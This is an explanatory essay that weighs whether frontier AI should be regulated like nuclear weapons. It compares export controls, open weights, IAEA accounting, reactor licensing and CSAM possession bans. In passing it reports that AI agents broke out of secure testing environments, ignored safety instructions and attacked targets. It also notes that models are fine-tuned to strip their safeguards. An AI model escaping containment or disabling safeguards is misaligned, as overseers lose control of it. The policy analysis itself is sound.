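# Are current machine-learning techniques dangerous enough to be regulated like nuclear weapons?

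## The question, the techniques and the levels of regulation

Some people hold that today's artificial intelligence (AI) models, or the methods that produce them, are so dangerous that the law should control them as strictly as nuclear weapons. Others think the danger is unproven, or that such controls would fail or cost too much. The argument mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It also concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that does not yet exist and would greatly exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

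The question entered mainstream politics in 2026. On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic, a leading AI developer, from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models (Kahn, 2026). In September the governor of Illinois, JB Pritzker, called AI "dangerous on the level of nuclear weapons" in a television interview, according to ABC News' *Gov. Pritzker* (2026). Three days later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules. The maximum penalty would be 20 years in prison, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). President Trump, however, calls the fears about AI a "hoax".

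People have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and about fifty other things. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that the nuclear comparison has become the dominant one. But people don't always use it to argue for control. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended that the country try to develop advanced AI first, through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the academic literature, found that writers use the comparison for several purposes that don't require the two technologies to be alike. Asking what exactly could do the harm, how much harm it could do, and which rule would prevent it is therefore more useful than counting similarities and differences.

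### What "current techniques" means

Nearly all frontier developers follow the same basic recipe. It starts with a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are numbers called weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which here means the same thing as weights. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and alter it.

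Pretraining comes first and uses enormous amounts of data, mostly text in the case of a language model. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, next fragment of a word). An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the actual next word more likely. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next word. The error is 0.69 if the network gave that word a 50% chance and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. Training lowers the average error over trillions of words. The network acquires facts about chemistry because they help with prediction, and it acquires dangerous facts along with useful ones unless someone has filtered them out of the text.

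The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers commonly use scores from human raters to teach a model to be polite and to refuse harmful requests. For mathematics and programming, a computer can score the attempt by checking whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests. Developers have also used this training to get models to write out long chains of reasoning before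 they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from this later training, and from letting models compute for longer when they are used, rather than from model size alone.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Fine-tuning costs very little compared with pretraining, and it works just as well for harmful purposes. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. In a variant called distillation, the examples are the outputs of a stronger model. Some researchers have needed as few as 1,000 such examples, so some of a model's ability can be copied from its answers even while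 its weights stay secret.

The last technique, turning a model into an agent, needs no training. A developer writes ordinary software that gives the model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or a command line, then feeds back the result of each action and asks for the next one. With this software and the same weights, a chatbot that can explain how to break into a server can also attempt the break-in.

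### What the strongest models can do

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that by the end of 2025, leading models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The complexity of the software tasks that agents could finish was doubling about every seven months. Most experts still agreed that models could not carry out multi-day projects independently or solve mathematical problems that need a novel insight.

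That list of limits is out of date. In late 2026 the strongest models often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a summer 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, rates them as very good and "maybe superhuman" at hacking. The models also misbehave in ways that older chatbots could not. *March Us Toward the Summit, Not the Chasm* (Pritzker, 2026) cites agents that broke out of secure testing environments and ignored explicit safety instructions.

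### Technique, model and weights

A regulator who calls "AI" dangerous might mean the technique, which is the published know-how for training such systems. The regulator might instead mean a particular trained model that its developer runs on its own servers and rents out, or the fact that anyone can download the weights of some models, called open-weight models, for free. These dangers call for different rules, and two events from the summer of 2026 show why.

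Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order on June 12 and switched off both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer that night. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government relaxed the controls about two weeks later and Anthropic turned Fable 5 back on worldwide. The order could cut off access because one company controlled the machines the models ran on.

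On July 27 the Beijing company Moonshot AI posted the full weights of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company released a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure with them. If a government learned a month later that Kimi K3 could do something terrible, Hugging Face could delete the page, but every copy already downloaded would still work, on computers Moonshot cannot monitor. A rule about open weights therefore has to apply before release. Even if someone found and erased every copy, which is very unlikely, a company with enough chips could use the technical report to train a similar model. A rule against the technique would therefore have to restrict the chips, the research, or its publication.

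Developers' safeguards also depend on who holds the weights. Filters that screen questions and answers sit outside the model, so a user who runs a downloaded copy can leave them off. Further training can remove the refusals that earlier training instilled, and there is no account monitoring for downloaded copies. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was drawing over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and they knew of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing copies already downloaded.

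*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once the weights are available or the know-how diffuses. This seems plainly right for weights but is overstated for know-how, because a person who has read every paper on pretraining still needs a warehouse of chips. The Astral Codex Ten post recalls that in 2016 critics of open AI expected the technology to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a model could run a frontier laboratory. In practice, people with the weights can use and adapt a model but mostly can't improve it beyond the frontier.

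This is reassuring only for a limited time, because advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Unless something changes, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model this winter will probably be available for download by the end of next year.

### Three readings of "powerful enough"

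"Dangerous enough" can refer to harm that AI has already done. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to make, share or possess in most countries. Criminal groups and state-linked hackers use general-purpose AI in their operations. None of these harms comes near the death toll of a nuclear detonation, so anyone who requires a record of mass death before strict regulation would answer no. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, agreed that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not yet occurred, but warned against treating that absence as evidence of safety.

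The phrase can also refer to the harm present models could do if they were misused or malfunctioned. The evidence here is different, and consists of tests, experiments and expert judgement. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. This is a much weaker finding than showing that the models would help.

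The size of the harm matters too. Armentrout, in *Pritzker assembling Illinois Artificial Intelligence Cabinet to assess possible AI threats*, reported that under an Illinois law of July 2026, a risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people through expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Someone could believe that current models meet that threshold but could do far less harm than a hydrogen bomb.

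The most alarming claims concern the future systems that the same techniques will produce. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned in September 2026 that unregulated AI development "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That warning is about future systems, and it could be right even if no existing model is dangerous. Des Browne, a former UK Defence Secretary, makes the same kind of case in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. Browne writes that a nuclear weapon is an instrument that cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, whereas a superintelligent system could do all three.

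Much of the public disagreement comes from people reading the question differently. "Nothing terrible has happened" is a fair reply to the claim about past harm, but it does not answer Coxon. The readings also imply different targets for regulation. If the worry is how today's models could help a terrorist, the natural targets are those models, especially their open weights. If the worry is the next generation of models, withdrawing today's products achieves little, and the law has to regulate training itself. Lawmakers would have to do this on thin evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma", because early rules may prove useless or harmful and late ones may leave society exposed.

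### Five levels of strictness

"Regulation" covers everything from a label to a prison sentence. The scale below runs from the mildest kind of rule to the harshest.

| Level | What the law demands | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | Makers publish or report certain facts | Ingredient lists on packaged food |
| 2. Compulsory testing | The product must pass set tests, but no regulator has to grant permission | Laboratory tests of children's toys in the United States |
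| 3. Approval before training or release | Nothing proceeds until a regulator agrees | New medicines, before trials on people and again before sale |
| 4. State control of inputs, with inspection | The state decides who may hold the key ingredients, and inspectors check | Enriched uranium for power stations |
| 5. Prohibition, including possession | Nobody may make, share or keep the thing | CSAM |

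Regulating AI "like nuclear weapons" means applying levels four and five. Most countries have promised never to own a nuclear weapon, and they let international inspectors account for the material that could go into one. Licensing AI models the way governments license medicines would change the industry drastically, but it is only level three.

Strong warnings about danger don't always come with a high level of regulation. The Illinois law that Pritzker signed requires companies to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to annual outside audits, which puts it at levels one and two. Pritzker also opposes a ban on superintelligence, arguing that it can't be done because AI already exists. The Sanders–Casar bill covers more of the scale. It would ban superintelligence and require federal approval before other advanced systems are deployed. A government could also combine levels by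 requiring approval for closed models and forbidding the release of open weights above some capability threshold.

### The main positions

Browne wants Britain to ban the development of superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, The Irish Times' reprint of a 2026 *Financial Times* column, describes the nuclear comparison as reasonable and calls for an AI disarmament treaty between the United States and China, but predicts that attempts at regulation will probably fail. Pritzker favours binding national and international rules without a ban.

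Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system for open weights, in which a developer may open a model only as far as it has demonstrated the model's safety. In the joint letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, but they reject prohibition because defenders need capable models too. Google and OpenAI joined them within days, but Anthropic did not, according to *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026). The Astral Codex Ten post takes a position in between, with no ban for now but a prediction that governments will impose one after the first AI-assisted disaster.

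Others reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology that people can easily copy, and only one of several things that make weapons easier to acquire. Having more physics PhDs would also make weapons easier to acquire, it argues, but nobody regulates doctorates like weapons. Trump wants faster growth and has announced an "AI Force" to achieve it.

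## How nuclear control works and how far it fits AI

Governments apply very different rules to a nuclear warhead, a kilogram of plutonium and a nuclear power station. Someone who wants AI regulated "like nuclear" could mean any of these sets of rules. In the United States, a private person who makes or possesses an atomic weapon faces at least 25 years in prison, but private companies own most of the country's reactors and sell the electricity.

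| What the rules cover | Who may have it | How the law controls it | Level of strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | A handful of states | Prohibition for everyone else | 5 |
| Fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction | States and companies with permission | Accounting, physical protection and inspection | 4 |
| Power plants | Licensed companies and public utilities | Approval before construction and before operation | 3 |

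### The bargain between states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, came into force in 1970 and now has about 190 members. It gives them unequal duties. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons because they, or the Soviet Union in Russia's case, had exploded one before 1967. They promise not to help other states get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and opens its civilian nuclear programme to inspection. In exchange, it gets a recognised right to civilian nuclear technology and help in developing it.

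The arrangement has gaps. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. A member can leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Still, some eighty years after nuclear weapons were first used, only nine states have them.

### How inspectors account for material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. States founded it in 1957, after US President Eisenhower proposed it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. The term "IAEA safeguards" refers to the agency's accounting of nuclear material and its inspections, not to the refusals and filters that AI developers call safeguards.

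The basic unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium it depends on enrichment, the share of the atoms that are uranium-235, which readily sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, typical reactor fuel 3% to 5%, and weapons material about 90%. A significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 if the uranium is at least 20% enriched, and 75 kg if it is less enriched. Critics have long argued that these figures are too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

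The IAEA also aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a state could turn into bomb parts within days or weeks, within about a month. The goal is three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

The accounting resembles a stock-take in a warehouse. The operator of a plant measures what comes in, what goes out and what is there, and for each period works out:

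material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a storage site starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 110 kg. It should end the year with 310 kg. If the operator measures 309.4 kg, then 0.6 kg is unaccounted for, and the inspectors have to judge whether measurement error can explain the difference.

Inspectors check the operator's figures by counting and weighing containers, measuring their radiation and sending samples to laboratories. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched material since the last visit, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again. They can also detect missing material by testing a random sample. If someone has emptied 10 canisters out of 100, an inspector who tests 21 at random has about a 92% chance of finding at least one of the empty ones.

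Accounting still has two weaknesses. First, a small percentage error in a very large plant is a large amount of material. If a factory separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Second, accounting can only reveal a loss from stocks that a state has declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA responded with a voluntary additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and collect dust to test for traces of nuclear work.

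Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can give governments early warning, but the agency can't punish anyone. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, and states decide what to do. Afina and Lewis (2023), who criticize the nuclear analogy in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* for the London think tank Chatham House, call the agency's record extraordinarily successful. They credit it with helping to reverse violations, except in Iraq and North Korea, "including thus far in Iran". In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites.

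### Licences for power plants

National regulators license nuclear plants. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve a reactor before a company builds it and again before the company runs it, though the company can apply for both approvals together. The applicant must analyse how the plant could fail, for example if a cooling pipe broke or an earthquake cut the power, and show that barriers and backup systems would contain the damage. Many countries call the written argument for this, with its supporting evidence, a safety case. After approval, inspectors work at the site full time, and the regulator can order a shutdown.

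To get a licence, a nuclear operator must show that its reactor is safe. The regulator can refuse without showing that the reactor would melt down. Companies can sell most other products, including AI in most places, until someone shows that the product is dangerous.

### Information that is born secret

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, almost all information about designing nuclear weapons or producing fissile material is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it until officials declassify it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Ordinarily, a document becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The nuclear rule applies even to a private citizen who has never seen a government file.

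The doctrine's main test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article. The government sued, and a federal judge stopped publication, reasoning that wrongly blocking the article would restrict free speech for a time, while wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear annihilation.

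The information did not stay secret. During the case a researcher found a weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs. That September a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing much of the article's information. The government dropped the case, *The Progressive* published the article, and no higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

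Secrecy looks like the weakest part of nuclear control. Morland's magazine article explained how the hydrogen bomb works, but no reader is known to have built one, because readers don't have plutonium. Nuclear control could survive leaks because it relied on restricting a scarce and detectable material. It also relied on fear. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people, so everyone who negotiated the later treaties already knew that the weapon worked.

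### The proposal of an IAEA for AI

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in a short post, *Governance of superintelligence*, that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI projects. An international authority would inspect systems, require audits and limit deployment for any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. They wanted companies and open-source projects below the threshold to be free of licences and audits. The proposal was meant for future superintelligence and would not have covered the models of 2023.

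UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea of an agency that year. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that Altman also suggested a domestic version, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI. More than three years after OpenAI's post, no IAEA for AI exists.

Belfield (2024) gives the fullest defence of the idea in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The plan starts with national rules that would require developers to notify the government before a very large training run, and later to get its approval. An International AI Agency would monitor whether each country enforces such rules, promote research and share the benefits of AI. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries in good standing with the agency could import the most advanced AI chips. This copies the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty quite closely, except that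 countries would accept inspection in return for access to chips instead of reactors.

People who propose such agencies often confuse two kinds of nuclear inspection. As Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, explain in *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), the IAEA inspects a country to check that its civilian nuclear work is civilian, while arms-control verification lets rival states check that each is keeping its promises to the other, such as a limit on missiles. Checking that a company has reported its training runs resembles the IAEA's work. An agreement between the United States and China to pause the most advanced training would be arms control, which has no standard verification procedure. For example, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed very intrusive inspection, while a worldwide network of sensors monitors for nuclear tests from a distance.

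### Harm, and how certain it is

Klyman and Piliero note that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has not caused mass deaths. Gibbons points out that a president who orders a nuclear launch could kill millions of people in half an hour, whereas harm from a released model comes later, when people misuse it at scale.

Gibbons still finds one part of the comparison useful. The American president can order a nuclear launch alone, which polls find makes most Americans uncomfortable. The head of an AI company can similarly make a decision that affects millions of people. But a president decides whether to use a weapon that stays in military hands. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Gibbons quotes, Panda and the international relations scholar Christopher LaRoche argue that nothing in the nuclear world resembles giving the public a general, improvable capability. This difference makes nuclear rules harder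 to copy for AI, but it hardly makes releasing a dangerous model less worrying.

The objection about certainty is weaker now than it was in 2023. Afina and Lewis wrote in June of that year that there was "no hard scientific evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk posed by AI", which was reasonable to say about the chatbots of the time. The developers' findings about biological and chemical weapons date from 2025, and the AI agents that broke out in the summer of 2026 went on to attack a variety of targets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. There is now hard evidence of dangerous abilities and failures of control, where in 2023 there was very little, though it doesn't show that AI will cause human extinction.

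The nuclear side of the contrast is also partly uncertain. Hiroshima proved that one bomb can destroy a city. Afina and Lewis cite calculations that fewer than 100 weapons would ruin the conditions for human habitation. That claim, like the claims about superintelligence, comes from a model of something that has never happened. It is better supported because the physics behind it is much better understood, but governments still built the nuclear control regime without waiting for a nuclear war.

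Governments adopted nuclear controls only after Hiroshima. Several scholars therefore compare AI today with the years from 1938, when scientists discovered nuclear fission, to 1945. During that time, physicists knew that a bomb was possible in theory, but nobody had seen one. The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret. A historical study covered in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* found that his success was at best limited or ambiguous. So the nuclear case doesn't provide a precedent for adopting strict AI rules before a disaster.

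### Ingredients and copies

A state can't build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. AI Frontiers describes the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others can't get elsewhere. It argues that AI has no such ingredient. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them into China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own.

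Belfield replies that the supply of AI chips is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear goods. Each of the specialised goods on the international list of nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Frontier training is also hard to hide or afford. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP), 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. Belfield thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. The data centre for that run would draw about 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce.

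Belfield is more persuasive about today's frontier. But the computing needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling as methods improve, while a bomb still needs kilograms of fissile material. A chip threshold that catches every dangerous model this year may miss an equally dangerous one in three years. Belfield acknowledges that the case for the scheme would be much weaker if progress stopped depending on ever larger training runs, or if developers could spread a run across many sites. Chip controls might therefore help at the frontier for a while, but they can't work for as long as controls on plutonium.

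The ease of copying is a bigger difference. A country that helps another to build a bomb has to move reactors, centrifuges, fuel or scientists across borders while intelligence agencies watch. Transferring model weights takes only a download, and Belfield doesn't really dispute that nobody can recall them after release. Belfield's plan would therefore require approval before training and add a "release gate", at which a regulator could refuse to let a company deploy a model that fails its tests. This answers the objection for future models, but not for weights that are already public. The nuclear regime has no equivalent problem, because a state can't copy plutonium.

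### Civilian value and private ownership

Nuclear technology divides less cleanly into peaceful and military uses than critics often claim when they contrast it with AI. Klyman and Piliero describe enrichment to bomb grade and the extraction of plutonium as having no peaceful purpose, but France extracts plutonium from spent fuel to make new reactor fuel. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and enriching uranium from its natural state to 4% already takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%. Peaceful and military programmes can therefore use the same machines for different lengths of time, which explains why Iran's enrichment alarmed its enemies.

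But inspectors can at least measure uranium enrichment as a percentage, whereas no test measures how military an AI model is. As Klyman and Piliero observe, a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve toxin. This overlap affects what civilians would lose under strict rules, as well as how those rules are designed. Civilians lose nothing when the law forbids them to own warheads, but a ban on frontier models would take away a tool that people use for medicine, mathematics and ordinary work.

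AI Frontiers adds that a nuclear weapon's value is binary, since even one old bomb transforms a state's position, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. This is a good objection to treating today's models like warheads, because a gradual increase in usefulness leaves no obvious threshold for regulation. The objection is weaker against proposals aimed at superintelligence. AI Frontiers calls superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept, but concedes that it could give its creator a lasting advantage of the binary kind.

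Private ownership of AI is less of an obstacle to nuclear-style control than people tend to assume. Governments built the first bombs, whereas in 2023 companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments produced two, by Klyman and Piliero's count. But private firms own nuclear power plants and still obey inspectors. Belfield expects regulation to focus on only five to ten of the world's largest companies, a small number for a regulator to watch. The June export-control order against Anthropic also showed how quickly a government can act against a private developer in its own country.

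International control is more awkward, because a state that signs a treaty has to answer for companies it doesn't run. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space.

### Checking that others comply

Afina and Lewis note that inspectors can detect even tiny traces of fissile material, and conclude that IAEA-style verification can't work for software. This holds better for finished models, which leave no such traces, than for training, which takes place in enormous data centers that use as much electricity as a city. Belfield proposes usage reports and audits for these data centers, which could reveal a large undeclared training run much more easily than a stolen or downloaded copy of a model.

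Even good instruments might not be enough. Panda and McKeon argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. The talks on banning all nuclear tests are an example. According to Daley (2026) in *Proving the Negative*, the difference between the American and Soviet positions in early 1963 came down to how many inspections each side would allow on its own territory every year. The Soviet Union offered three and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal because neither side could reliably check those from outside.

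### What scholars have taken from nuclear history

Sophia Hatz's 2025 review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It sorts them into studies of the technology's early years, international security, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety rules. Hatz accepts most of the differences between nuclear technology and AI that critics list, but many of the works use the nuclear case as a warning or as a source of concepts for thinking about rivalry. Finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a useful lesson.

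One group of works borrows from nuclear strategy. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal modeled on nuclear deterrence, no great power would dare to race alone for superintelligence because each would know that a rival could sabotage its AI infrastructure. Another proposal, "Chips for Peace", would share the benefits of AI with countries that regulate its development and keep key inputs from those that don't. Critics object that a club of advanced states would entrench inequality, as many countries say the Non-Proliferation Treaty does.

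In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control the raw materials for nuclear energy and hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, one of the teams Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They think a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable situation would look like.

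Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study Hatz also covers, find some encouragement in the same failure. Between 1944 and 1951, serious people considered ideas that would normally have sounded naive, including giving up a national monopoly on the bomb. A frightening technology can briefly make people willing to consider such ideas. But the strict regime that people now want to copy took about 25 years to arrive, and by then there were tens of thousands of warheads. If superintelligence comes within ten years, as some expect, a regime that took that long would be too late.

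### The power-plant comparison

Much of this debate overlooks that some advocates want AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer worked as AI grew more capable. He called for layers of backup and slow, careful planning, as in nuclear plants, so that one human mistake can't lead to disaster.

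Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, presented Robinson's remarks as a call for regulation, but the passages Hürriyet Daily News quotes are about how laboratories should operate, and name aviation alongside nuclear power. Robinson was plainly not proposing to treat AI models like warheads. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure that its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. That week it also shelved the launch of a new model that had failed the company's safety tests. OpenAI made that decision itself, whereas at a nuclear plant the regulator would have had the final say.

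Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argued in *Time* in October 2023 that AI companies invoked nuclear danger based on hypothetical risks, without accepting the engineering discipline that nuclear regulators impose. Belfield's plan partly addresses this criticism, because it would require developers to submit a safety case before a frontier training run, as operators do before they build a reactor.

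A safety case would be harder to write for AI. Nuclear engineers know how a reactor works and can calculate how hot the core gets if a pump stops. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for a model with trillions of weights. An honest regulator might find that no developer's safety case was good enough, and licensing would then amount to a pause. Supporters of licensing may think a pause is right, but they should say so, because comparing AI regulation to power plant regulation makes it sound milder.

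Most objections to the non-proliferation comparison don't apply to the power-plant comparison. Regulation like that of power plants doesn't need a scarce ingredient or an agreement with China, and it works on private companies. Critics of the non-proliferation comparison recommend similar regulation. Afina and Lewis, who reject the IAEA as a model, recommend an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged launches, audits and risk assessments. AI Frontiers also prefers that agency as a model, along with the body that sets international aviation standards. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons.

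However, a licence binds the company that applies for it, not a private individual who already has a copy of the weights. To regulate that individual, the law would have to make it a crime to possess the weights.

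## How bans on child sexual abuse material work and how they reached AI models

Bans on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) already make it a crime to keep certain computer files, as a law against possessing AI weights would. In England a person can get five years in prison for keeping such an image, even without showing it to anyone. Unlike nuclear control, such a ban doesn't need a scarce ingredient or international inspectors. In 2026 Britain passed a law extending its ban from the images to some of the AI models that produce them.

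No published author appears to argue that governments should treat dangerous general-purpose models like CSAM. The comparison is still useful because the British law is an example of a possession offence for weights, and because it can help show which reasons for banning CSAM would apply to a model that could help someone build a weapon.

### Why possession is a crime

Criminal law mostly punishes people for what they do with things, not for having them. CSAM is an exception. American judges have explained why in detail, because the US Constitution protects free speech and the government has to justify any ban on what people read or watch.

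The US Supreme Court started from the opposite rule. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), it overturned a man's conviction for keeping obscene films at home. The Court held that Georgia could ban the sale of obscene films but could not control what someone watched alone at home. Georgia claimed to be protecting the man's mind, but the Court did not accept that as a legitimate reason for the law.

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the US Supreme Court let states ban the sale of CSAM even when it didn't meet the legal definition of obscenity. Making the images involves abusing a child. Circulating them harms the child again because they are a permanent record of the abuse, and selling them gives producers a reason to abuse more children. The Court weighed these harms against the images' value, which it called "exceedingly modest, if not de minimis".

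Eight years later, in *Osborne v. Ohio*, the Court allowed states to punish possession at home as well. Ohio's aim was to protect children by destroying the market, not to improve viewers' minds. The judges thought it reasonable to expect that punishing viewers would reduce demand and therefore production.

Most of this reasoning depends on the image showing a real child. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to computer-generated images that only appeared to show one. The Supreme Court rejected four government arguments for that extension and struck it down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

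| The government's argument | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Offenders could use the images to groom children | The state can't ban material for adults because a child might see it |
| The images encourage viewers to commit abuse | A remote link between an image and a later crime is not enough |
| Banning virtual images would help to eliminate the market for real ones | If the two were interchangeable, virtual images would drive out real ones, since few producers would risk prosecution |
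| Prosecutors can't easily tell virtual images from real ones | The state can't suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech |

On August 25, 2026, a federal appeals court applied that ruling to modern AI in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). It held that the government could not prosecute the defendant for keeping obscene AI-generated images at home if they showed no real child, but the charges of producing and distributing them remained. The government had made essentially the same four arguments, and the judges considered themselves bound by the Supreme Court's answers. They had misgivings because AI can now make images that pass for photographs, and two of the three asked the Supreme Court for more guidance. The judges also looked at research on whether viewing such material leads people to abuse children, but what they found was inconclusive.

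Another appeals court was less protective in *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a case about receiving images. It held that the Constitution does not protect obscene images even if the children are fictional. A separate federal provision from 2003 covers computer images indistinguishable from photographs of real abuse. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar, called the provision constitutionally dubious in Stanford Law School's podcast discussion *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*. Prosecutors have sometimes avoided these constitutional questions by charging people only for images of real children found on the same devices.

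In Britain, possessing child sexual abuse material is illegal whether an image shows a real child, uses a child's likeness or depicts an invented child, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The Home Office defends the ban in its *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, arguing that AI images often feature real children, that offenders use them for grooming and blackmail, that they normalise abuse, and that their volume makes real victims harder to identify. The US Supreme Court rejected some of these arguments in 2002, although its ruling did not address altered pictures of real children.

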